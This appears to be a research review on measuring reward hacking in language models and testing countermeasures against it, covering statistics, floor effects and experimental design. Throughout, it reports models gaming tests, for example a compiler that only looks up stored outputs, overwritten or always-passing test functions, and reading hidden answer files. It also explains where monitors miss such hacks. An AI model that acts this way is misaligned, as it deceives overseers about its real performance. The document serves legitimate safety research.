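*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a larger "reward hacking gap" in weaker models. The benchmark contains 30 programming tasks, from small file parsers to an operating system kernel. Each task has visible tests that check one feature at a time and hidden tests that use several features together. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Both weaker and stronger models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones failed more of the hidden tests.

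Most of this gap came from unfinished or badly designed programs, and deliberate exploits were rare. In a database task, for example, some programs could join tables, group rows and filter results separately, but failed when a query combined these operations. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate hacking, and under the definition used here it is closer to an accidental pass.

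The clearest of these exploits came from Codex, a strong coding agent from OpenAI. Asked to write a C compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" only looked up these outputs, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Codex had earlier written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the automated search that managed its attempts chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. SpecBench thus gives good evidence that weaker models write less reliable software, but little evidence that they exploit tests more often.

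Comparisons within a model family are harder to dismiss. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 hacked less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. The newer models could presumably still edit a test file. More likely, changes in their training made them less willing to do so, and this outweighed any effect of greater ability.

Small models can also hack very often when the exploit is easy. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B hacked at a rate of 79%, higher than the 14-billion-parameter model in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, though the environments are too different for a fair comparison. Researchers sometimes prefer small models for this work. *From Rebound to Remedy*, a 2026 paper, used Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B partly because they predate the routine use of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, so any hacking would come from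 the experiment's own training.

*Every Model Cheats* (2026) tested 22 models on hacking into computer systems, a task where they could cheat by, for example, finding published solutions online. Under the ordinary prompt, all but one cheated at least once, including small models and models without special training in reasoning. The paper also cites the UK AI Security Institute, which found no clear trend between capability and cheating. The 22-model result does not show that the models cheated equally often, but it does show that nearly all of them were capable enough to find and use at least one exploit.

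### Ability does not determine the hack rate

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) varied how hard an exploit was to find while keeping the task the same. Models played the word-guessing game Wordle on a system where a file contained the answer. At the easiest level, the prompt told the model where the file was. At the next, the model had to list the contents of its own folder. Higher levels hid the file in subfolders and finally encrypted it. For three of the five models, the hack rate fell steadily as the exploit became harder to find.

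The other two, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, hacked in every one of 30 attempts at the easiest level and in none at any other. This sharp drop in Wordle most likely means that they didn't look for the file at the harder levels, since both could find it. Listing a folder is trivial for such models, and in a wider set of games, with the answer one subfolder deep, Qwen 3.6 Plus read it in 12% of sessions and Kimi K2.5 in about 2%.

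The same model may also use one kind of exploit and not another. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini never read a hidden answer in these games, but they exploited planted bugs in the games' code in 28% and 40% of sessions. Roth and colleagues caution that a weaker model may trigger such a bug by accident. These two models could have been used to test a countermeasure against exploiting bugs, but a countermeasure against reading hidden files would have scored perfectly on both even if it did nothing.

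A capability threshold is therefore specific to a model, an exploit, an environment and an amount of training. A model above the threshold can hack, but how often it does depends on many other factors.

Training can affect how often a model hacks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared two DeepSeek models that share the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, hacked in 0.6% of attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had large-scale reinforcement learning instead, hacked in 13.9%. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's abilities, so the comparison doesn't separate willingness to hack from ability. But the exploits included reading files left beside the task and inventing intermediate results, which a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 could surely have done.

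Differences among the strongest current models are larger still. Phan and colleagues planted opportunities to cheat in tasks ranging from mathematics to creative writing, and most took little more than opening a file to exploit. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol cheated in every creative-writing task and in none of the software-engineering tasks. Earlier models cheated less even when they found an opportunity, so noticing more opportunities does not fully explain the higher rates of some newer models.

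The hacking rate can also change a great deal without further training. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from ImpossibleBench, and it hacked 29% of them. When they gave it notes it had written in earlier sessions while correcting tests that really were out of date, it hacked 74%. The model was equally able to edit tests in both conditions, but a countermeasure had more than twice as much hacking to prevent when the model had the notes.

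## What a near-zero hack rate can and cannot show

When a model trained with a countermeasure has a recorded hack rate of zero, the countermeasure may have worked, there may have been no hacking to prevent, or the model may have hacked without anyone noticing.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports an ambiguous zero hack rate of this kind. MONA is a countermeasure that trains an agent to plan only a short way ahead, while an overseer with more foresight rates its actions. The test environment is a small grid world where the agent can score twice by blocking the camera that watches it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent hacked 91.5% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never hacked and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, the agent in the best run still never hacked, but it did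 the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the 91.5% comes from the original experiment, which trained for about a million steps. An ordinary run of 1,536 steps would have shown whether an agent with so little training hacks at all.

Undetected hacks are harder to rule out. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put the solutions and tests for 89 command-line tasks in a folder that agents were not supposed to explore, and logged every access. The log shows for certain when an agent entered the folder, but it does not record other kinds of cheating, so the team treats its hack rates as lower bounds.

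A countermeasure can also change which hacks occur, and so how many of them a detector misses. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave coding agents nine problems with faulty tests, most of which rejected valid solutions. The countermeasures were a written policy against hacking and a tool for reporting faulty tests to a human. With both in place, hacks fell from 85 to 19 in 360 attempts, or by 78%. Gomez used two detectors: a language model that read the final code, mainly for hardcoded answers, and a program that checked whether the agent had edited the test files. Edited files made up 35 of the 85 hacks before and 15 of the 19 after. With only the first detector, Gomez might have counted 50 hacks before and 4 after, a reduction of 92%. (Gomez counted every edit to the tests as a hack, although in 30 of the 35 cases the submitted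 solution was correct.)

### Absolute and relative reductions

The same countermeasure can look better or worse depending on how researchers express the reduction. The hack rates in this table are invented:

| | Without the countermeasure | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Stronger model | 60% | 55% |

The countermeasure halved hacking in the weaker model, from two hacks to one in 1,000 attempts per condition, which could easily be luck. It reduced hacking by only 8% in the stronger model, but that was a drop of 5 percentage points, fifty times the weaker model's drop of 0.1 points.

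In Gomez's results, Kimi K2.7 Code went from 4 hacks in 45 attempts to none with both countermeasures, a reduction of 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 25 to 11, a reduction of 56%. But the evidence that the countermeasures worked is stronger for Gemini. If they had no effect, all four of Kimi's hacks would still fall in the 45 untreated attempts by chance about 6% of the time. A split as uneven as Gemini's would occur less than 1% of the time.

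Readers can judge such results only if they see the hack rates before and after the countermeasure. Thaman reports both for environments where closing loopholes cut hacking from 6.5% to 0.8%, a drop of 5.7 percentage points and a relative reduction of 87.7%.

### How many attempts it takes

The chance of seeing no hacks in n independent attempts is again (1 − p)^n, where p is now the model's true hack rate. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a zero, set this chance to 5%:

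(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, as *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) explains. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients.

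No hacks in 45 attempts is compatible with a hack rate of up to 6.7%, and no hacks in 1,000 attempts with a rate of up to 0.3%. To bring this upper limit down to one in 100,000, a researcher would need 300,000 attempts without a hack. The limit applies only to the model with the countermeasure and doesn't show what the rate would have been without it.

For that, researchers need a second group of attempts without the countermeasure. If p₁ is the unmitigated hack rate and p₂ the rate with the countermeasure, the number of attempts needed in each group is roughly

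n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

| Unmitigated hack rate | Rate with the countermeasure | Attempts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 20 |
| 60% | 55% | 1,530 |
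| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |

Three of these countermeasures halve the hack rate, but detecting the change takes over a thousand times as many attempts at the lowest starting rate as at the highest. When the hack rate without a countermeasure, p₁, is small, detecting a halving takes about 47/p₁ attempts per group. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B had a hack rate of 0.09% before training, so detecting a halving would take about 52,000 attempts per group, slightly more than all the rollouts in a 200-step training run.

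An experiment may be too small to detect a countermeasure's effect even if the countermeasure removes every hack. In Gomez's experiment, Kimi hacked in 8.9% of attempts without a countermeasure. By the formula, showing that a countermeasure had eliminated these hacks would take about 80 attempts per group, and Gomez had 45. Gomez therefore drew the main conclusions from eight models combined, and had decided in advance to exclude any model that hacked in less than 8% of attempts without a countermeasure. Six of the 14 models fell below that threshold, including two that never hacked.

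These calculations assume independent attempts, but repeated attempts at one problem tend to turn out alike. In Gomez's experiment, the unmitigated hack rate ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another. About 31% of the variation in whether an attempt was a hack lay between problems, and each problem had 40 attempts per condition. The standard correction, called the design effect, is

1 + (40 − 1) × 0.31 ≈ 13

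For conclusions about this kind of problem in general, the 360 attempts give about as much information as 27 independent ones. If none of the 360 had been a hack, the rule of three would have given an upper limit on the hack rate of about 11%, rather than the 0.8% it gives when all 360 are treated as independent.

Few researchers report calculations like these. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks in which only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

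### Why more samples from the same run do not help

Many countermeasures act during training, so the relevant sample size is often the number of training runs. Sampling more attempts from a trained model gives a more precise hack rate for that model, but doesn't show what would happen if the team trained it again. *SimHack* (2026) predicts a range of times when hacking might take off, because repeated runs of the same training recipe can go differently.

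Suppose the model would start hacking in 30% of training runs with a countermeasure. The chance of this happening in none of three runs is 0.7³, or 34%. Taking 10,000 samples from each of the three finished models would not change this. The team would need nine runs for a better than 95% chance of seeing a model start hacking at least once.

Treating samples from one run as separate experiments is a mistake called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from a single network simulation, which count as one experiment, not a million. The guide recommends summarising each run as one number and analysing those numbers. For reward hacking, the number could be the final hack rate or whether hacking became frequent during the run, since models often end a run hacking either most of the time or hardly at all.

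*Why2Speak* (2026) shows how misleading a single training run can be. It compared two reward objectives, with three runs each, on a measure called the dependence gap. Every run gave a statistically significant result, but for one objective the results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A team with only one run could have reported a significant effect in either direction.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) did ten runs per condition and counted how many ended in hacking. Without a countermeasure, all the runs on hard coding problems ended in hacking, as did 60% of those on an easier set. With one countermeasure, a monitor that reads the model's internal activations, none of three runs on the hard problems ended in hacking. These were favourable cases, because the team had trained the monitor on earlier runs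 that presented the problems in the same three orders.

Three clean runs are good evidence that the monitor had an effect, because all ten unmonitored runs had hacked. If monitoring made no difference, the chance that the three clean runs among the thirteen would all be the monitored ones is 1 in 286. But if the model had hacked in only 60% of unmonitored runs, as on the easier problems, there would be a 6% chance of three clean runs with no monitor at all. Three runs are also too few to establish how reliable the monitor is. A monitor that failed in 63% of runs would still have a 5% chance of showing no failures in three. Even with ten clean runs out of ten, the upper limit on the monitor's failure rate would be 26%.

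### Good countermeasures look no better than useless ones

A floor effect also hides how good the best countermeasures are. In Gomez's experiment, Claude Fable 5 hacked in 5 of 45 attempts without a countermeasure and never hacked with any of the four countermeasures: the reporting tool, the written policy, both together, or a short instruction not to hack. But across all eight models, the hack rates were 16.9% with the short instruction, 15.0% with the tool, 9.7% with the policy, and 5.3% with the tool and policy together.

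When countermeasures all produce a hack rate of zero, they differ only in overhead. Claude Fable 5 used 22.2 messages per attempt without a countermeasure, 25.0 with the short instruction, 25.6 with the policy and 23.5 with the policy and tool. If the hack rate is also zero without a countermeasure, the option with the least overhead is to use none, and a developer who chose on that basis would discard the best countermeasure along with the useless ones.

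*From Rebound to Remedy* tests separately whether countermeasures reduce hacking and whether they harm normal learning. When the models could overwrite their evaluator during training, the hack rates without countermeasures were 99.9% and 78.9%, which left plenty of room for a reduction. The team also trained models without that access, where it could compare only coding ability, and the differences were within sampling error. A team that unknowingly tests countermeasures on a model too weak to hack can measure only their effect on normal learning.

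A floor effect also occurs when an earlier countermeasure has already nearly eliminated hacking. In *Countdown-Code*, removing examples of hacking from the data used before reinforcement learning kept hacking near zero for the whole run. Any further countermeasure tested on that model would have seemed to work, even if it had no effect.

The choice of tasks can produce a floor even in strong models. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth and colleagues ran four leading models on two existing benchmarks. The models hacked in 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, but in at most 2% of attempts on EvilGenie, a set of programming problems with easily hacked tests. Gomez also used EvilGenie, but deliberately picked nine problems with faulty tests, where earlier work had found most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested in both experiments, hacked in 13% of attempts at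 those nine problems, though the set-ups also differed in other ways.

### A misalignment test that required a cipher

Tests for emergent misalignment can also have floor effects. Golechha and colleagues reused six misalignment tests from the Anthropic experiment they were reproducing. In one, Exfil Offer, a model could misbehave only if it could read rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Most open models could not read it and scored 0% for misalignment. The team removed the test from its metrics.

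If the test had stayed in, a countermeasure against emergent misalignment would have scored perfectly on it. A stronger model might also have seemed more misaligned only because it could read the message.

A test stuck at zero also lowers any average that includes it. For one of the team's most misaligned models, the four scores listed are 2.5%, 5.5%, 4.0% and 65.0%, which average 19.3%. The published overall score is 12.8%, which is the sum of those four scores divided by six, as if two more tests had scored zero.

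### Assay sensitivity

Tests on models too weak to find exploits lack what medical researchers call assay sensitivity. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E10, defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Its list of factors that can undermine assay sensitivity includes enrolling patients who do not have the disease, and enrolling patients who tend to recover without treatment, which leaves no room for the drug to help. Testing a countermeasure on a model that never hacks is much like testing a drug on patients who do not have the disease.

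If a trial finds that one treatment works better than another, that result proves the trial could detect a difference, which is called assay sensitivity. If it finds no difference, either the treatments are equally good or the trial could not tell them apart. The guideline emphasizes trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an established one, because two drugs also look alike when neither works. Running such a trial poorly can make the new drug look better. Similarly, when researchers judge a countermeasure only by the absence of hacking, a weaker model, a shorter training run or a detector that misses more hacks makes the countermeasure look better.

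The guideline's closest parallel concerns side effects. If a harm is equally rare with a drug and with a placebo, that alone does not show that the drug doesn't cause it. The trial should ordinarily also include a positive control, which is a treatment that does cause the harm, to confirm that the researchers would have noticed it.

One positive control in a hacking experiment is to add known hacks to the attempts and check whether the detector finds them. Another is to include a countermeasure that is sure to work, such as closing the loophole. If that doesn't lower the hack rate, no other countermeasure could have lowered it by preventing that exploit. Golechha and colleagues had something similar in their misalignment tests. They trained a model on insecure code, which earlier researchers had found to cause emergent misalignment, and its overall score rose by about 4 percentage points.

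A sham countermeasure works like a placebo, which looks like the drug but lacks the active ingredient and so shows how much of an improvement comes from simply being treated. A sham monitor would flag attempts at random, as often as the real one does. Sham data cleaning would delete the same number of examples at random, and a sham instruction would be a neutral sentence of similar length. Gomez's test of a reporting tool would have benefited from a sham version, because the tool's description also told the agents that reporting a problem is always preferable to gaming the tests. Gomez acknowledges that this wording may account for part of the effect. However, a sham cannot fix a floor effect, since a model that never hacks will score zero with both the real countermeasure and the sham.

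The comparison with medicine is imperfect. An inert sham is hard to write for a language model because any text can change the model's behavior. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the forbidden folder in 48% of attempts with no warning and in 60% after a vague warning not to exploit vulnerabilities, although the difference could be due to chance. A positive control may also work differently from the countermeasure under test. Closing a loophole stops even models that would ignore an instruction, so a successful positive control shows that there was hacking to prevent, but not that the instruction was tested fairly.

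The most serious difference from drug trials is that researchers often test a countermeasure on a small model but plan to use it on a much larger one, whereas doctors test a drug on people who resemble its future patients. Even with perfect assay sensitivity (the ability to tell an effective countermeasure from an ineffective one), a test on the small model does not cover exploits that only the larger model finds.

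## Measuring the hack rate without the countermeasure first

When a countermeasure acts during training, researchers have to train the model a second time without it to measure the unmitigated hack rate. Training another copy with the loophole closed is also useful, because it helps them work out what caused the hacking and how much the countermeasure hurt the model's performance.

### Four conditions

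The full design compares one model in four conditions:

1. Untrained: the researchers give the original model tasks with the loophole open and count its hacks.
2. Closed: they repair the harness so that the exploit earns nothing, and train a copy of the model.
3. Open: they leave the flaw in place and train another copy with no countermeasure.
4. Treated: they leave the flaw in place and train a further copy with the countermeasure.

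They then test all four models on new problems, with the loophole open to measure hacking and with it closed to measure honest ability. The open model's hack rate is the hack rate without the countermeasure.

Comparing the open model with the untrained one shows how much hacking the training added. If the untrained model already hacks in half of its attempts, the behaviour may come from earlier training or from a confusing prompt. Comparing the open model with the closed one shows whether the flaw caused the hacking, since reinforcement learning on code might have changed the model's habits anyway. The treated model then shows how much of this hacking the countermeasure prevented:

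share of hacking prevented = (open rate − treated rate) ÷ (open rate − closed rate)

If the open model hacks in 60% of attempts, the treated model in 15% and the closed model in none, the countermeasure prevented 75% of the hacking. When the open model rarely hacks, the denominator is close to zero and the result means very little. In a test with 1,000 attempts per model, an open rate of 0.1% is one hack. The countermeasure then scores 100% if the treated model never hacks and 0% if it hacks once.

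The closed model also shows how much honest skill a model can gain from the tasks. If it solves no more problems than the untrained model, the experiment cannot measure how much a countermeasure harms learning. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* describes an experiment with this limit. Its countermeasure gives a model a harmless, easily satisfied wish for a high score, and at test time the developers tell the model that it already has the highest score. The team trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems where one test was wrong, so a correct program could not earn the reward. The model hacked in about 10% of test attempts, compared with about 100% without a preparatory stage of training on examples. But the flawed problems taught the model nothing useful, and the team acknowledges that not training it at all would have worked best.

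### Overwriting the tests on LeetCode problems

*Steering RL Training*, published in December 2025, has all four conditions. The team wanted an exploit that Qwen3-4B would learn from training alone, without hints or examples, and tasks on which a correct answer always earned full reward. They used medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They named the evaluation function, `run_tests()`, in each prompt but did not mention that the model could overwrite it.

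An attempt counted as a hack if the program passed the model's own version of the tests but failed the real ones. In the evaluation problems, the function had one of ten similar names, such as `verify_answer`, so the model could not hack just by writing a memorised name.

| Condition | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.09%, including attempted hacks |
| Closed | about 0% |
| Open | about 79% |
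| Treated: penalties, perfect monitor | about 0% |
| Treated: screening, perfect monitor | 0.9% |

The hack rate without the countermeasure was 79%, so there is no floor effect for this exploit. In another 14% of attempts, the open model solved the problem correctly but overwrote the tests anyway, so it tried to replace the tests about 93% of the time. Its test function sometimes returned at once without checking anything, and sometimes printed the results or checked only the easy examples from the problem statement.

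The comparison with the closed model has a small weakness. The closed model's prompts did not mention an evaluation function, so they differed from the open model's prompts in wording as well as in the loophole. A stricter comparison would have mentioned the function in both sets of prompts and protected it in the closed model's case.

Prompt wording can greatly change the hack rate. When the team expanded the open model's prompt to say that the function raises an error if any test fails, the hack rate after training was only about 21%, although this was a single run. If a researcher measured the unmitigated rate with the short prompt and then tested a useless countermeasure with the longer one, the countermeasure would appear to have cut hacking by 58 percentage points. The untreated and treated runs need the same prompt, unless the prompt is the countermeasure.

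The perfect monitor served as a positive control. It could see the results of the real tests, which developers often lack. Its success showed that penalties and screening can prevent this exploit if the monitor is good enough. The team then made the monitor less accurate by reversing some of its verdicts. With penalties and a monitor that was right 90% of the time, one of three runs ended in hacking, and the average hack rate was 15%.

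A monitor this accurate can still leave the model with an incentive to hack. The team set the penalty equal to the reward for passing, so both can be counted as 1. If the monitor errs in 10% of cases, a hack earns 0.1 on average, because it earns 0 when the monitor catches it and 1 when the monitor misses it. An honest failure averages −0.1, because it normally earns 0 but the monitor wrongly flags it 10% of the time. On a problem the model cannot solve, hacking is therefore worth 0.2 more than failing honestly, and the penalty would have to be larger than 1.25 to remove that advantage. In the run that failed, the monitor missed a few hacks at around step 50, and the model ended up hacking often.

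A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right only 80% of the time during training. Yet with penalties it kept the hack rate at 0% in all three runs. The team suggests that the probe may have picked up early signs of hacking. A monitor based on another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time but caught 85% to 95% of hacks. It still gave some protection with penalties, but two of the three runs with screening ended in hacking. Both versions made the model worse at coding.

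Most runs ended either with almost no hacking or with a hack rate of 40% to 60%, so an average over runs may not match the rate of any single run. If two of the three runs behind the 15% average had no hacking, the third must have hacked in about 45% of attempts.

For inoculation prompting, researchers also have to check that the model hacked during training. One of the team's prompts told the model that its only objective was to pass the tests. In one run with this prompt, the model never started hacking, so that run could not test the method, however little the model hacked afterwards. Adding an explanation of the loophole to the same prompt gave the best protection but also reduced coding performance the most. In other runs, the model hacked almost every time even after the team removed the prompt.

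With a perfect monitor, models treated with either penalties or screening unexpectedly solved more problems honestly than the closed model did. The closed model is therefore a useful baseline for honest ability, but not an upper limit. The team suspected that something like attempted hacking may persist even without a loophole, but did not establish the cause.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, the version of this work presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, adds a medical conversation task in which part of the reward favours agreeing with the user. In a later study of this task, Wong and colleagues added a leading question to each patient's message, suggesting a diagnosis that was right half the time. The untrained model already hacked by going along with wrong suggestions, so counting the runs with any hacking would have been pointless. The team instead measured how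 far the hack rate fell.

The same study shows how a high unmitigated rate lets researchers rank countermeasures. On a task where the model wrote short biographies and could hack by inventing facts, an improved probe lowered the hack rate by 9 percentage points. The best language-model monitor lowered it by 86.2 points, which eliminated the hacking. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

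### Making honest reward scarce

A low hack rate without a countermeasure may mean only that the tasks are too easy. *From Rebound to Remedy* (April 2026) trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems, with and without the ability to rewrite the test function. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. When the models could rewrite the test function and there was no countermeasure, the hack rate reached 99.9% for Phi-4-mini and 78.9% for Llama.

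Both models went through the same three phases in five runs each. During roughly the first ten steps, they often rewrote the tests, but they wrote real checks that their own programs then failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly and rarely succeeded. After that, they began to replace the checks with print statements, which cannot fail, and hacking took over.

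Without an untreated run for comparison, a researcher who trained Phi-4-mini for 20 steps with a countermeasure would have seen it stop rewriting the tests, and might have credited the countermeasure with a decline that happens anyway.

The team then replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini now solved enough problems honestly that it never went back to hacking, while Llama solved fewer and did go back to it. Phi-4-mini could hack, since it had done so almost every time on the harder problems. But any countermeasure tested on Phi-4-mini with only the easier problems would have seemed to work perfectly.

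Easier problems may differ from harder ones in other ways, so the team also varied the amount of honest reward directly. It kept the easier problems but capped the number of correct attempts per step that could contribute to training, with caps from 50 down to 10. Both models began hacking successfully sooner when the cap was lower, which is strong evidence that scarce honest reward drives the hacking. Wong and colleagues also found that including easier problems in training can reduce hacking.

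The countermeasure in *From Rebound to Remedy* is called Advantage Modification. The team compared a model's internal activations on pairs of everyday sentences, where one sentence of each pair involved taking a shortcut. This gave it a "shortcut direction" in the activations. During training, each attempt gets a score for how far its activations point in that direction. In Phi-4-mini and Llama, this score distinguished hacks from other attempts very well. A randomly chosen hack had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-hack about 97% of the time. One version of the countermeasure then reduces the reward of high-scoring attempts:

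adjusted reward = reward − 2 × z

Here z is how many standard deviations the attempt's score is above its group's average. Attempts with below-average scores keep their full reward. The team found that Advantage Modification suppressed hacking more robustly than removing the shortcut direction during generation.

The formula also shows that the unmitigated hack rate affects how well the penalty works, because the penalty for each hack shrinks as hacks become more common. Assume that the penalty applies once per attempt and that the scores separate hacks from other attempts perfectly. If a share q of the group hacks, each hack has z = √((1 − q) ÷ q). A successful hack earns 3.5 before the adjustment and an honest failure that compiles earns 0.5, so the penalty outweighs the gain only if z is greater than 1.5, which requires q to be below about 31%. When half the group hacks, z is 1, and a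 hack still earns 1.5 after the penalty. Researchers who tested this countermeasure on a model that seldom hacks would therefore see it only under the conditions that suit it best.

### Harder versions of the same tasks

Harder tasks can also raise the hack rate of models that are no longer being trained. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (May 2026) gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data, analysing logs and speeding up programs, all of which they could solve honestly. In one log task, the honest solution took about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file of precomputed answers in a neighbouring folder and copied them in two calls.

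The countermeasure was to harden the environment, and the untreated condition was the same environment without the hardening. Thaman tested four measures separately and together:

| Environment | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| No hardening | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Restricted file access | 4.1% |
| Stricter grading and protected files | 3.8% |
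| All four | 0.8% |

The models completed almost as many tasks with all four measures as with none (82.8% against 83.2%), so the hardening cost them little.

The average hides large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had hack rates of 0% on the standard tasks, so no hardening could lower them. Four others hacked in less than 1% of attempts. Adding up the standard rates of all 13 models, these six account for only about 5% of the total, while five models trained mainly for reasoning account for 81%. If the hardening had done nothing at all for the six, the average could still have fallen by as much as 95%. The reported reduction of 87.7% is therefore good evidence about models that hack often, but almost none about the six that rarely do. (The 13 standard rates average 4.6% rather than 6.5%, perhaps because the hardening comparison also covers long sequences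 of tasks, so these shares are approximate.)

Thaman also made a harder version of each task, with two to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks. A successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12, while the exploits stayed the same.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
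| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Across all 13 models, the average hack rate doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. Neither of the increases from 0% is statistically significant by itself. The zeros on the standard tasks are compatible with true rates of up to 1.3%, so Opus 4.5's hack rate may not have changed.

As Thaman stresses, the case for a real effect rests on the pattern across models, since all 13 hack rates rose on the harder tasks. If difficulty made no difference and each rate were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of this would be 1 in 8,192. Excluding the two Claude models, whose rates started at 0% and could not fall, the chance is 1 in 2,048. That is still very small, although rates for models from the same company probably tend to move together. So harder tasks do appear to raise hack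 rates, but most of the evidence comes from models that already hacked on the standard tasks. It is plausible but unproven that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 follow the same pattern.

Part of the increase may be due to decoys, since the harder tasks contained more of them. Thaman's hardening removes decoys along with cached answers, treating both as material that an agent should not be able to find. If some decoys led models to read forbidden files, the harder tasks gave models more opportunities to hack as well as requiring more work.

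Higher hack rates make countermeasures much cheaper to test. By the usual formula, detecting a halving of DeepSeek-V3's hack rate would take about 7,800 attempts per group on the standard tasks and about 1,170 on the harder ones. For Sonnet 4.5, it would take about 2,600 attempts per group even on the harder tasks. At Thaman's stated cost of $5 to $50 per attempt, the two Sonnet 4.5 groups would cost at least $26,000.

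Longer sequences of tasks also raised the hack rate, with a sharp increase at length five. The fifth step is the first that a model cannot check itself, because the grader evaluates it on hidden data. Thaman also built sequences from much simpler tasks and recommends them for cheap tests on smaller models. But the average hack rate on these simpler sequences was only 2.3% at length five, compared with 8.1% for the main tasks. A researcher who uses them to test a weak model may save money on each attempt but need several times as many attempts to observe the same number of hacks.

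### Anthropic's October 2026 experiments

MediaPost's *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave* (October 20, 2026) reported on research into models that take shortcuts to a high score. Its date and wording suggest that the research was on GRAFT, a countermeasure that Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) had presented the day before on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. The full paper is *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The team, most of whom came from the research programme MATS and one of whom was at Anthropic, measured an untreated baseline.

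GRAFT adds two sets of new parameters to a model. When a monitor flags a hack, training updates only one of these sets, and the developers delete that set after training. The monitor does not change the reward, so the model gains nothing by learning to fool it.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and arithmetic puzzles in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model returned both its solution and the function that tested it, so it could hack the task by writing a test that always passes, removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the always-passing test. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on examples that included hacks so that hacking would start reliably. This training brought its hack rate to 4.7%.

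Without a countermeasure, the model came to use the always-passing test in most attempts. Two of the three untreated runs also collapsed, and honest performance fell far below the starting model's. With penalties, the model never used the always-passing test but removed the rule about repeated numbers in about 26% of attempts. The monitor would have reported a hack rate of zero. With GRAFT, the true rate was also close to zero, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning.

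GRAFT runs also provide some evidence that there was hacking to prevent. Before the team deleted the extra parameters, the models used the always-passing test in up to 38% of attempts. The untreated run is still needed, because GRAFT may itself change how much a model hacks during training. But measuring hacking before the deletion would reveal a run in which the model had never learned to hack.

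Another comparison resembled a sham countermeasure. The team added the same two sets of parameters and deleted one after training, but ignored the monitor and updated both sets on every attempt. These models still hacked in about 22% of attempts, so deleting parameters alone cannot explain GRAFT's near-zero rate. The team did not train a model on the same puzzles with the loophole closed. The nearest equivalent was training only on LeetCode problems without exploits, which taught the model no hacking but improved its puzzle-solving only slightly.

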